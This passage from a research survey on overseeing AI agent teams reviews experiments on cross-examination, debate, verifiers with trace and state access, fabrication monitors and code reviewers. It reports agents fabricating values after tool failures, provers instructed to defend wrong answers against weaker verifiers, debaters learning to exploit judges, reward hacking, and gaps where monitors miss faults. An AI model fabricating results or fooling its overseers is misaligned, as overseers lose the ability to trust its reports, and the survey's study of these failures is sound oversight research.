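With 100 requirements and c = 0.9, this is 0.991. The organiser would need more than 300 passed checks to reduce the chance of accepting a bad schedule to 5 per cent. Over that many checks, the organiser's own mistakes would probably also cause a good schedule to fail, so the method offers almost no guarantee that a good schedule will be accepted. Better checks help much more than longer questioning. Under assumed rates of human error, Zhang and colleagues calculated that the chance of accepting a wrong product of two matrices was at most 3.3 per cent with five quick random tests, compared with 6.2 per cent when a person did the full multiplication once.

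A question-only overseer can't run even this simple check without access to the original records. With that access, it would get its evidence from the records and use its questions mainly to find the right place in them.

Agents also break the other conditions. The claim must be precise, but "the bug is fixed" isn't precise until somebody specifies which orders must produce which charges. The thing being examined must stay the same during questioning, but a worker with editing tools can change a file after hearing a question about it. The questions must be unpredictable, but a worker may be able to guess what an overseer running on the same model will ask. Zhang and colleagues suggest reserving a fixed share of the questions for checks drawn at random from a complete list, so that the worker's answers can't steer the overseer away from every fault.

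Provers are difficult to keep apart in a team that shares a project folder and exchanges messages. Even if an orchestrator questions two workers separately, they may agree on a false answer because they use the same model or have read the same misleading file. Babai, Fortnow and Lund's result allows for provers that planned their answers together, but only because the mathematical structure of the verifier's questions exposes the plan. An orchestrator that just compares two ordinary replies does not have this protection.

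An honest worker can also fail the examination. In the theory, an honest prover can always answer satisfactorily, but a language model may not know why it did something, and its explanation may not describe how it reached its result.

### Experiments with cross-examination

Although the guarantees don't carry over, questions might still catch many mistakes in practice. *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) tested this with two roles. One model made a factual claim. A second model, the examiner, questioned it, asked follow-up questions for up to five turns, then decided whether the claim was correct. The examiner had no documents, and in two of the three set-ups it was the same model as the one that made the claim. Because the examiner also gave a verdict, it was not strictly limited to asking questions.

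With ChatGPT in both roles and a majority vote over three examinations, cross-examination reached an F1 of 0.85 at detecting false claims on PopQA, a set of factual questions. The best alternative, telling the model to answer "I don't know" when it was unsure, scored 0.65. This comparison overstates the strength of cross-examination, because about 54 per cent of the claims were false and rejecting all of them would have scored 0.70. The error rates are more informative, with the examiner missing 16 per cent of the false claims and, judging by its precision, wrongly rejecting about 15 per cent of the true ones. That is a good result for a 2023 model using questions alone.

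Cohen and colleagues concluded that follow-up questions were important. With GPT-3 in both roles, removing follow-up questions lowered F1 on another question set from 0.78 to 0.68. But the 0.78 came from a majority vote over three examinations. A single examination with follow-up questions also scored 0.68, so most of the gain probably came from repeating the examination.

The method works when a false claim conflicts with other things the model says. In a sample of 96 examinations, the witness had answered at least one question wrongly in about 80 per cent of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim. For example, one witness claimed that an octahedron has eight corners (it has six) and repeated the error when the examiner asked about it. A worker that has misunderstood its task could give equally consistent wrong answers.

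The examiner also rejected most of the false answers that the models gave on request, 87 to 99 per cent with ChatGPT and majority voting. The models were asked only to give a false answer, though, not to defend it under questioning. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) describes a more systematic questioner, which breaks a model's explanation into simple statements and writes yes-or-no questions, each with the answer that would be consistent with the explanation. Like the verifier in the graph protocol, this questioner has an expected answer before it asks, but comparing the model's answer with it shows only whether the model is consistent with its own explanation.

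Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, came closer to the form of an interactive proof. A prover model answered a multiple-choice question and supported its answer with three to five smaller claims. A verifier model could accept, reject, or question the weakest claim, for up to 12 turns. The researchers state that the mathematical guarantees don't transfer. They instead measured whether answers were more often correct when the verifier accepted them and the prover never changed them.

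They usually were on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, but less often on the harder Humanity's Last Exam. The table uses counts from Zhang and colleagues, who drew on the same project's records. An answer counts as accepted only if the prover kept it throughout.

| Prover and verifier | Test | Wrong first answers accepted (misses) | Right first answers not accepted (false alarms) |
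|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 7 of 47 (15%) | 50 of 151 (33%) |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 2 of 45 (4%) | 70 of 153 (46%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | GPQA Diamond | 3 of 8 (38%) | 81 of 190 (43%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 134 of 417 (32%) | 72 of 96 (75%) |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 110 of 298 (37%) | 57 of 215 (27%) |

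On the harder test, Haiku accepted a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that it challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't assess. An overseer that knows too little to ask a useful question may therefore be worse than no overseer, if people trust its approval. The stronger pair accepted more of the right answers but still accepted more than a third of the wrong ones.

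Lying provers did no better than mistaken ones. Zhang and colleagues told Sonnet the correct answer to each GPQA question and instructed it to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers (6.1 per cent). When Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18 (9.1 per cent), a difference that could easily be chance. Both rates are below the 15 per cent of Sonnet's honest mistakes that Haiku accepted, probably because the honest mistakes occurred on hard questions, while the lies covered easy questions too. A prover trained to deceive might do much better than one merely instructed to.

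Asking more questions helped in some cases. When Haiku had to challenge at least one claim before accepting an answer, the accuracy of accepted answers rose from 84.2 to 89.9 per cent, but the share of questions with an accepted answer fell from 77 to 65 per cent. A simpler method, which had Sonnet answer each question eight times and accepted only unanimous answers, did slightly better than either, with 91.5 per cent accuracy on 72 per cent of questions. However, the two methods made partly different mistakes, and questioning usually needed fewer model calls. Zhang and colleagues report higher accuracy for the Sonnet and Haiku pair, 93.5 per cent on 108 accepted answers, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

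### Experiments with debate and consultancy

Researchers who test debate often compare it with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and a weaker judge can ask it questions. Consultancy resembles oversight by questions more closely than debate does. In many experiments, the researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer to argue for half the time, so the judge can't just trust it.

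Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about a story that only the debaters could read. After a debate, model judges answered 76 per cent of the questions correctly and human judges 88 per cent, compared with 48 and 60 per cent without help. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked the genuine quotations, so the judges didn't depend entirely on the debaters' honesty.

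Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) extended the tests to mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. Debate again did better than consultancy, but when the judges could see the same material as the debaters, debate didn't consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) objects that most of the favourable results come from experiments that create an artificial barrier by hiding material from the judge. The objection is weaker for restricted overseers, because those without access to the files really do face that barrier. But in an agent team they would also need something like Khan's program to confirm that quotations from the files are genuine.

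Later studies also gave mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 507 people chose between a true and a false statement on little-known scientific and technical subjects, before and after a session of debate or consultancy. Debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Consultancy left it almost unchanged, at 51.3 per cent before and 48.8 after. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so even the judges who read debates remained unreliable.

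The effect of debate on model judges depended on the model. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, although that fall could be due to chance. A team that uses a model as its overseer therefore can't rely on results from human judges.

In earlier comparisons of debate with consultancy, the consultant unfairly had to defend an answer it might not have chosen itself. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, fixed this by having a proposer solve a programming or logic problem and defend its own solution. In the debate version, a critic could agree or disagree with that solution. Debate improved the judge's verdicts over consultancy in three of five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a version of F1 that averages the scores for correct and incorrect solutions. It had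 no effect in the other two.

In the pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other pairs, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge tended to report the disagreement without checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the result fits the theory, in which a verifier gains from an argument only when the argument ends in something the verifier can check.

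Elasky and colleagues also tested whether the exchange itself mattered, and found no measurable difference when they removed every speech after the proposer's solution and the critic's opening statement. In preliminary tests, letting the judge ask questions between speeches had no significant effect on accuracy either, which they describe as consistent with Khan and colleagues' findings. This is the most direct evidence on adding questions to an overseer's powers, and it is discouraging. However, the judges could already see the problem and the proposed solution, so they needed questions less than an overseer that sees only a worker's report.

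According to Elasky and colleagues, a 2025 study by Joshua Engels and colleagues compared four kinds of oversight game across larger gaps in ability and found that debate gave weaker overseers the best chance of success. Success became rarer in all four games as the supervised system grew stronger. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues in which training with debate reduced reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. They also cite work in which debaters trained against a weaker judge learned to exploit it. A fixed questioner could face the same problem if workers train against it for long enough.

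### Questioners in real systems

Several systems include an agent whose role is to ask probing questions, but this agent usually has other powers as well. *MAPS* (2025), a team of agents for solving problems, has a critic that asks questions such as "What assumptions are you making?" The critic also scores each of four steps in the solution, and the system repeats the weakest one. Any improvement could therefore come from the scores or the second attempt rather than the questions.

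Pirmoradi, Momeni and colleagues (2026), in *Scriptorium*, describe a library search system for groups of researchers, with seven specialised AI agents. Its critic, called Socrates, reads the group's searches, the titles and abstracts of documents members have saved or discarded, and the last eight messages in their chat. It lists up to four gaps in the evidence and ends with one question meant to sharpen the research. If a user asks whether a claim is right, Socrates can also say whether the evidence supports it.

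Socrates therefore does more than ask questions, and it questions people, not other agents. It is closer to a no-tool overseer that gives advice. The surrounding program restricts what it can read, but the 100-word limit and the closing question are only instructions in its prompt. The designers chose to end with a question partly because of an earlier study, in which people judged the logic of arguments better when an AI system phrased its explanations as questions than when it stated conclusions. That is a reason to expect questions to help human readers, but a language model may respond differently.

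Pirmoradi and colleagues have built the system and published its prompts but have not yet measured its effects. They plan to study whether members become aware of each other's work, which agents members use and when, and whether limiting what each agent reads increases users' trust. None of these measurements would show whether the critic's questions lead to better searches, or whether a critic that only listed gaps would do as well.

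No study described here compares a question-only overseer with a less restricted one in the same team of agents. Such a study could give the same workers the same tasks with planted faults, and vary only whether the overseer may ask questions, state findings, or do both. It would also need a control in which the worker reviews its own work for the same length of time, since a question may help just by making the worker look again. Zhang and colleagues have proposed a related experiment with human reviewers. One group would check a whole claim at once, another would check it piece by piece from a fixed set of evidence, and a third would have to ask for the same evidence. Comparing the last two groups would show whether asking for evidence has any benefit beyond having it available.

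## Experiments that vary what the overseer can inspect

An overseer that can only ask questions has to rely on the worker for facts. Several research groups have measured how much more an overseer finds when it can inspect the trace, the environment state or test results itself. In most of their experiments, the worker has already finished, and a model called a judge or verifier decides whether it succeeded.

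### Judges with and without tools

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave judges 516 recorded attempts at 155 tasks, each labelled as a success or a failure. In the search tasks, an agent used the web to answer a question. In the data tasks, it reorganised files or changed a database. In the graphical tasks, it edited a presentation, document or spreadsheet through the same on-screen interface a person would use.

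A text-only judge had to decide from the record of the attempt. A judge with tools could also search the web or inspect the final files, database or desktop, which the researchers rebuilt by replaying the recorded actions. For example, it could open a spreadsheet to see whether it contained the new column.

Tools raised the F1 of both models that the researchers tested in every area:

| Area | Attempts | GPT-5 mini, text only → tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, text only → tools |
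|---|---|---|---|
| Search for many items | 27 | 0.61 → 0.66 | 0.64 → 0.72 |
| Search in several linked steps | 156 | 0.68 → 0.76 | 0.63 → 0.82 |
| Files | 129 | 0.60 → 0.68 | 0.60 → 0.73 |
| Databases | 100 | 0.66 → 0.67 | 0.66 → 0.73 |
| Presentations | 42 | 0.45 → 0.76 | 0.58 → 0.83 |
| Documents | 24 | 0.48 → 0.72 | 0.70 → 0.79 |
| Spreadsheets | 38 | 0.64 → 0.82 | 0.70 → 0.80 |
| Average of the seven areas | 516 | 0.59 → 0.72 | 0.64 → 0.77 |

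Each model gained an average of 0.13. Both gained most on presentations, probably because it is hard to tell from a list of clicks how a slide ended up. The figures are imprecise because the sets are small. Over three runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for DeepSeek with tools on presentations was 0.67 to 0.99.

F1 in AJ-Bench measures how well a judge recognises successful attempts, so it can rise without the judge catching more failures. On the file tasks, DeepSeek's miss rate, the share of failed attempts it passed, was 50 per cent without tools and 49 per cent with them. Its F1 rose because its false-alarm rate, the share of successful attempts it rejected, fell from 30 to 9 per cent. On multi-step searches, its miss rate rose from 21 to 36 per cent with tools, while its false-alarm rate fell from 49 to 17 per cent. GPT-5 mini's miss rate, however, fell in six of the seven areas.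 A designer who wants an overseer mainly to stop bad work should therefore expect less from tools than the F1 gains suggest.

In a few cases tools lowered the F1 too. In a smaller test of other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 dropped from 0.70 to 0.63 on the file tasks. GPT-5 mini's dropped from 0.61 to 0.51 on searches for many items when the researchers ran it in ReAct, a framework that makes a model write out its reasoning before each action. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.75 from the text alone, more than GPT-5 mini did with tools, so a stronger model can make up for missing tools.

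Shi and colleagues found that DeepSeek had usually called the right tools even when it made mistakes. Most of the mistakes came from misreading what a tool returned or drawing the wrong conclusion from correct evidence. In one task, a worker had to move all files with duplicate content into a separate folder, but it left one copy of each where it was. The judge compared the files and found seven pairs. It considered the strict reading, under which the worker had failed, but called the worker's interpretation defensible.

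### State, trace or both

AJ-Bench compares judges with tools to judges without them. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) goes further by comparing verifiers that differ in what they can see. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had carried out 100 requests, such as "audit my subscriptions", in a simulated collection of personal data. Each request had about 26 criteria for success, 2,586 in all. Two people with full access to the evidence graded every criterion, and a third settled their disagreements. They judged about 30 per cent of the criteria unmet.

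The researchers then ran five verifiers on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. All five saw the agent's final response. F1 here measures how well each verifier identified unmet criteria.

| Verifier | Environment state | Trace | F1 | Unmet criteria passed | Met criteria failed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Yes | Yes | 0.96 | 21 | 44 | $298 |
| Gandalf | Yes | No | 0.92 | 43 | 78 | $388 |
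| Archipelago | Yes, as changes between snapshots | No | 0.92 | 60 | 64 | $2,058 |
| Autorubric | No | No | 0.65 | 131 | 557 | $76 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Yes | Yes | 0.52 | 111 | 1,093 | $235 |

Sauron is the researchers' own system. The Agent-as-a-Judge in the table is a 2025 program, not the survey of the same name.

The two verifiers that could see only the state did far better than Autorubric, which judged from the final response. Adding the trace appears to help less, partly because only 411 of the criteria concerned how the agent did the work, such as whether it consulted a particular account first. On those, Sauron scored 0.97 and Gandalf 0.90. Gandalf did well without the trace because some steps leave evidence in the final state, and because an agent's response often describes what it did. The response is useful for this only if the agent describes its work truthfully.

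Agent-as-a-Judge had the same access as Sauron but marked as failed 1,093 of the roughly 1,800 criteria that the agent had met. A verifier that marked every criterion as failed would have scored about 0.46, not much lower than Agent-as-a-Judge. That system was built for judging code, and its fixed series of steps for finding files and passages may not suit a question about someone's bank account.

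These verifiers differ in much more than access, so the table can't show how much the trace itself contributes. Sanayei and colleagues tested that by removing Sauron's tools for reading the trace and changing nothing else. On 860 decisions, F1 fell from 0.96 to about 0.81. They had added many cases that only the trace could settle, so the loss on ordinary work would probably be smaller.

### How Sauron finds and checks its evidence

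A trace can be too long for a model to read reliably, so Sauron searches it. In one example from the paper, an agent is asked to track February spending and update a report on savings for a house, and it replies that it has updated the report. This reply has 51 recorded events and 30 criteria behind it.

One criterion requires the stored savings goal to be $20,000. Sauron's investigator, a model that gathers evidence, looks up the list of budget entries and then reads the stored goal. Another criterion requires the report's total for Amazon purchases to match the account data. The investigator finds $1,147 in the report and $1,832.48 in the account data recorded in the trace, so the agent has not met this criterion. A third requires the agent to have consulted the Chase bank account before it reported the total. The investigator can check this only in the trace. It has already found the account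 lookup, so it only needs to find the reporting step and check which came first.

By default, a search returns up to 20 matches and no response to a query exceeds 24,000 characters, but the investigator can ask for the next part of a long record. It handles related criteria together to avoid searching for the same evidence twice. If it runs out of time or queries, Sauron marks the remaining criteria as unmet and notes that the evidence is missing.

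Before giving a verdict, the investigator must submit each claim with the location of its evidence, and a program retrieves the material from there. The program can check exact claims itself, such as a stored value of $20,000. A claim that needs interpretation goes to a separate model call that sees only the claim and the cited passage. In the example, the program rejects a claim that the agent emailed the report because it can't retrieve the source the investigator cited. A final step accepts a verdict only if the verified claims support it.

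Turning off the checks on claims lowered F1 by 0.03 and the cost by 40 per cent. Giving the investigator the whole trace, instead of making it search, raised F1 by 0.01 and tripled the cost. In these tests, access to the trace mattered much more than the checks or the reading method.

Sauron still disagreed with the human graders on 65 criteria. In 62 of those cases they disagreed about what the criterion meant, which more access would not have settled. For example, Sauron failed a report that gave a billing date as "May 22" because the criterion said May 22, 2026.

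### Writes that silently failed

Sanayei and colleagues also planted faults in recorded runs, making 637 pairs of a faulty version and a matching version without the planted fault. The 13 kinds of fault included a missing but necessary tool call, a false claim in the final response, and a message that the user had not asked the agent to send. For this test, they also gave versions of Gandalf and Autorubric the full trace.

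| Verifier | What it could see besides the final response | Faults detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | State and trace | 97% | 2% |
| Autorubric with trace | Trace | 84% | 13% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | State and trace | 78% | 42% |
| Gandalf with trace | State and trace | 74% | 7% |
| Archipelago | State | 58% | 50% |
| Gandalf | State | 52% | 43% |
| Autorubric | Nothing | 51% | 68% |

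Many of the planted faults were visible only in the trace, which explains why verifiers without it did little better than chance.

To catch a silent write failure, by contrast, an overseer needs access to the final state. In these failures, the trace shows that a tool reported saving a value, but the value is missing from the final state. In the payment example, this would happen if the editing tool returned "file saved" but left the old code in place. The worker could then report a repair in good faith, and an overseer that read only the trace would have no reason to object.

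The score for each kind of fault is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. On silent write failures, Sauron scored 1.00, as did Archipelago, which compares the state before and after the work. Autorubric with the trace scored −0.20, so it flagged a larger share of sound runs than of faulty ones. Gandalf with the trace scored −0.10 although it could also inspect the state, probably because it relied on the trace without checking it against the state.

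Each verifier received a criterion that described exactly what to check. This made the test easier than real oversight, where an overseer watching a worker may have to notice a failed write without any hint. Sauron's designers also supplied the faults themselves, and they did not test Sauron against agents trained to fool it.

Locating unplanned errors was harder. Sauron had no environment state to inspect on TRAIL, a collection of 148 traces in which people had marked real mistakes. In the larger group of traces, from general-assistant tasks, it found 73 per cent of the marked locations and got both the location and the type of mistake right for 44 per cent. In the software tasks, it got both right for 10 per cent. The two other verifiers did worse on both sets.

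### A monitor that sees only the trace

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested an overseer on workers that were still running. They gave workers 30 tasks that used real files, small databases, a local web server and a limited set of shell commands. In each faulted run, they made one tool call fail in one of nine ways. In every task, the worker could still reach the right answer another way or honestly report that the data were unavailable. They counted an answer as fabricated if it stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact.

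Without an overseer, four worker models fabricated answers in 17.3 per cent of 2,100 such runs. The rate depended heavily on the fault:

| Fault | What happened | Fabricated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Partial result | The tool returned incomplete or degraded data as if nothing were wrong | 38.3% |
| Malformed output | The data came back corrupted | 16.4% |
| Permission denied | The system refused access | 15.3% |
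| Timeout | The tool took too long | 14.7% |
| Network error | The server was unavailable | 13.9% |
| Login required | The server refused access without a login | 13.2% |
| Failed command | The program ended with an error code | 11.1% |
| Not found | The tool reported that the item did not exist | 11.1% |
| Locked database | The database was busy | 6.1% |

The monitor was a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read the trace and could send instructions to the worker. It began reviewing the worker's steps once an error appeared. When the worker submitted an answer, a program checked whether the answer's main values appeared in any tool's output, and recalculated sums, averages and counts from the data the worker had retrieved. The monitor model then checked only whether the worker had answered a different question from the one asked. A veto returned the answer to the worker, which could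 revise it once.

With the monitor, fabricated answers fell from 17.3 to 10.8 per cent and correct ones rose from 45.6 to 56.3 per cent. Without the model's final check, fabricated answers were at 13.4 per cent and correct ones at 54.7 per cent. In Kaynar and colleagues' first version, the model alone decided whether an answer was fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 blocked wrong answers and 39 blocked correct ones. Moving most of the checking into ordinary code was therefore an important part of the design.

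As a worker, Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less often, but its share of correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points. Telling workers in their prompt never to invent values achieved part of the reduction without a monitor, lowering fabrication to 13.7 per cent, but it did not produce more correct answers.

Most of the monitor's checks failed on partial results. In one run, a worker received half the rows of a sales table, added them up correctly and reported revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. The monitor saw no error message, and the total matched the rows in the trace. The monitor took no action in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault, and fabrication fell only from 38.3 to 32.1 per cent. An overseer that could query the database itself could have discovered the gap by counting the rows, provided that its own query returned them all.

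### Where running tests belongs

Running a test falls between reading and writing, because a test run only to gather information can also create files, alter a database or send messages. The payment test places an order, so if the shop's test system connects to the real payment provider, checking the repair could charge somebody's card. The test also runs code that the worker wrote, and any harmful command in that code would run with the overseer's permissions.

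Zhu and Chang (2026), in *A Verifier Can Leak the Answer*, encountered a related problem in a simulated decision program rather than a language model. A check that intervenes in a system may change what it is supposed to measure, so they recommend stating which checks only observe and which intervene.

Sauron's tools for inspecting the original files and state are read-only, but its investigator can run Python in a disposable copy of the files. Such a copy needs to be isolated from the network and real services, because deleting it can't undo a payment or recall a message.

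The value of running code is clearest when the code looks right but behaves wrongly. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch, or proposed code change, for the web framework Django. The program was supposed to reject any value other than true or false, so the patch checked whether the value was in the pair (True, False). But Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so the patched program still accepted 1. This error is easy to miss when reading the code, but running it with the value 1 exposes the error immediately.

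*Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) tested models that judged patches by reading the project without running it. Some assumed what a function did without tracing its code, and some guessed how outside libraries behaved from their function names. Single model calls still reached 80 to 87 per cent accuracy, but the models had a known correct patch for comparison, which an overseer normally doesn't have.

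### Reviewers with and without test results

Few studies directly compare reviewers that can run code with reviewers that can't. Guo and colleagues came close by varying the evidence given to read-only reviewers. The main test used 122 attempts by GPT-5.4 to fix problems in Python projects, and 90 of those attempts were defective. Reviewers first received the changes with organised notes, including an unchecked list of things that might be missing. They then received the results of the projects' official tests.

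| Reviewer | Defective work rejected, notes → test results | Acceptable work rejected, notes → test results |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% → 98% | 75% → 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 69% → 96% | 66% → 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43% → 91% | 44% → 47% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 51% → 100% | 41% → 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% → 90% | 19% → 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% → 100% | 62% → 0% |

The improvement is so large because the researchers had used the same tests to decide which attempts were defective, so they had in effect given the reviewers the answer. More surprisingly, some reviewers still got it wrong. In a related test, Llama sometimes rejected a correct patch and claimed that the tests had failed, while quoting the line showing they had passed. Guo and colleagues therefore advise letting a program act on a decisive test result without asking a small model to interpret it.

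Giving reviewers more unchecked text did not make up for the lack of a test. None of the six reviewers did best with the full trace, and a deployed reviewer described later did better with less text.

A real overseer has no official answer and must often write its own tests. Guo and colleagues had a model do this, keeping a test only if it failed on the original code for the right reason. Patches that still failed the test were defective 82 per cent of the time, but those that passed were acceptable only 30 per cent of the time, barely above the 26 per cent rate for all patches. The complete system, which sent unresolved cases to Llama, caught 76 per cent of defective patches but also rejected 66 per cent of acceptable ones. An overseer can therefore treat a failed test as good grounds for an objection, but has little reason to approve a patch because it passed a single test.

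In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) found that the published code for one set of programming problems defined its checks but never ran them, so the tests could pass without checking anything. Earlier work that Farrag cites is mixed on whether models use test results. In one study, telling two model judges that all tests had passed had no significant effect on their verdicts.

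Farrag also found that models can review short programs well just by reading them. Six current models, asked only for a verdict, passed 1.0 per cent of buggy Python and Java programs and rejected 3.7 per cent of correct ones. The bugs were planted in small, self-contained functions with written requirements, so the models had little logic to trace and little need to guess what outside code did.

Real projects are harder, even for reviewers that can run code. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on 90 patches for Django. The reviewers could read the project, write files and run their own tests in sealed containers. All 90 patches had passed a benchmark's original tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 25 of those 55, a miss rate of 45 per cent, and no other model or setting did better.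 It rejected only 2 of the 35 correct patches.

That miss rate may be an overestimate, because a model that examined the labels judged that for 32 of the wrong patches, the original request might not require the behaviour they lacked. The experiment also had no read-only group, so it can't show how much running code helped. It does show that reviewers may not make full use of their access. With the same tools but at the lowest effort setting, Opus accepted 37 of the wrong patches instead of 25. Every review with no recorded thinking ended in approval.

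### Finished work and the power to write

Almost all these overseers judged finished work, so the environment state was unusually informative. An overseer that must approve a database command in advance can see what the database contains now, but not what the command will do to it. It could run the command on a copy, or check the real database afterwards, when the damage may already have happened. Scores such as Gandalf's 0.92 therefore probably overstate how much state access would help an overseer that approves actions in advance.

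The experiments mostly measure what an overseer loses when it sees less, and they also provide little evidence about the effects of letting it write. Some reviewers, such as those of Shen and colleagues, could write only in a sealed copy, and the researchers scored only their verdicts. TeamBench came closest to testing the power to write, but it compared overseers blocked from editing with overseers told not to edit, and did not compare either group with overseers free to make repairs.

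## Experiments with critics and advisers that cannot act

An overseer that can't edit improves the result only if the worker gets its comment in time, understands it and makes the right change. Anthropic and GitHub both offer overseers of this kind for coding agents, and several research groups have built others. Most of these overseers helped their teams solve a few more problems, though one team did worse. It is much less clear whether the lack of editing tools contributed to the gains.

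### Advice at the worker's request

Anthropic's advisor tool pairs a cheaper worker with a more capable model that gives advice. The worker carries out the whole task, and the adviser has no tools. Anthropic's *Advisor tool* describes a consultation step by step:

1. The worker decides that it needs advice and calls the adviser as it would call any other tool. The call is empty, and nothing the worker adds to it reaches the adviser.
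2. Anthropic's server collects the full transcript so far, including the worker's instructions, the descriptions of its tools, and every tool call and result.
3. The server sends the transcript to the adviser, along with separate instructions that Anthropic wrote.
4. The adviser writes its advice, usually a few hundred words. The server discards the reasoning behind it and passes only the advice to the worker.
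5. The worker continues with the advice in its transcript.

Because the server assembles the text, the worker can't leave out a step that went badly. But the adviser receives only what the worker has looked at. In the payment example, the adviser couldn't read the discount code if the worker had never opened it.

The worker doesn't have to follow the advice. Anthropic suggests instructing it to take the advice seriously but depart from it when a file or a failed step contradicts it. If the adviser is overloaded or the transcript is too long, the worker receives an error message and continues without advice. This is the opposite of a fail-safe default, but it is reasonable for a tool meant to improve quality. When the newest Opus model is the adviser, the developer can't check the advice because they receive only an encrypted version, which the server decrypts for the worker.

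### What the advice added

Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) gives results from the tool's release in April. With Claude Opus 4.6 as its adviser, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.7 percentage points higher on SWE-bench Multilingual than alone. This test has 300 software problems in nine programming languages, and Anthropic averaged the scores over five trials. The cost per task fell by 11.9 per cent, although Opus costs more to run than Sonnet. Advice can save money when a better plan lets the worker finish in fewer steps.

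However, the two sets of runs differed in more than the adviser. Sonnet without the adviser used adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how much to reason before it answers. Sonnet with the adviser had thinking turned off and received extra instructions for coding. Turning thinking off probably accounted for some of the savings. It may also have lowered the score, in which case the adviser contributed more than 2.7 points, but the extra instructions may have raised the score.

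Anthropic's test of a weaker worker, Claude Haiku 4.5, was easier to interpret. On BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, Haiku scored 19.7 per cent alone and 41.2 per cent with Opus as its adviser. Thinking was off in both cases, and Haiku didn't get the coding instructions. A gain that large on so many questions can't be due to chance. Haiku with the adviser still scored 29 per cent lower than Sonnet alone, but cost 85 per cent less per task.

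### When the worker asks

A worker benefits little from an adviser it rarely consults. In later tests, Anthropic added a reminder before the worker's second turn if the worker hadn't yet consulted the adviser. The reminder raised Haiku 4.5's pass rate by about 7 percentage points, had no measurable effect on Sonnet overall, and slightly lowered the pass rate of Opus workers.

The reminder can lower scores if the worker consults the adviser before learning anything about the task. After the reminder, the worker consulted the adviser immediately in 98 per cent of Haiku runs and 74 per cent of Sonnet runs. On tasks where the worker would normally have waited until the seventh turn or later, runs with the early reminder scored 3 to 4 points lower. According to Anthropic, the adviser has little information at that stage, and the early consultation can replace a better-timed one.

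The best timing also depends on the task. Stricter instructions from Anthropic, which required Haiku to consult the adviser before first changing a file, raised its pass rate on coding tasks by about 7.5 points, but a close variant lowered its accuracy on web research by about 4 points. For coding, Anthropic recommends that the worker consult the adviser after reading a few files and, on difficult tasks, again after making its changes and running the tests.

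An adviser is a poor safeguard if the worker decides when to consult it, because a worker that has misunderstood its task may see no reason to ask. Developers can force some models to consult the adviser, but most of the newest Claude models don't support that setting, so developers have to rely on written instructions. An orchestrator could avoid the problem by calling a reviewer itself at fixed points.

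### Why a better worker gains less

Anthropic reports that the benefit shrinks as the worker's ability approaches the adviser's. A better worker leaves fewer mistakes to correct, but each review still carries some risk of spoiling good work:

net gain = (failure rate × share of failures fixed) − (success rate × share of successes broken).

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the counts needed to work this out for a different kind of reviewer. Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for the same 116 problems, then reviewed their own programs and each other's. As reviewers, they could rewrite the programs but not run them.

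| Writer | Reviewer | Solved, before → after | Failures fixed | Successes broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 83 → 104 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Codex | Codex | 83 → 98 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude | Claude | 106 → 106 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude | Codex | 106 → 96 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

Claude fixed 79 per cent of Codex's failures and broke 6 per cent of its working programs, for a net gain of 18.1 percentage points. A reviewer with the same rates would add only about 1.3 points to Claude's programs, because Claude failed only 10 problems. The faults left in a strong worker's output are probably also harder to find, since Claude fixed only 3 of its own 10 failures. A reviewer that could only comment might break fewer working programs, but it would still have only 10 failures to catch.

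### Critics from another model family

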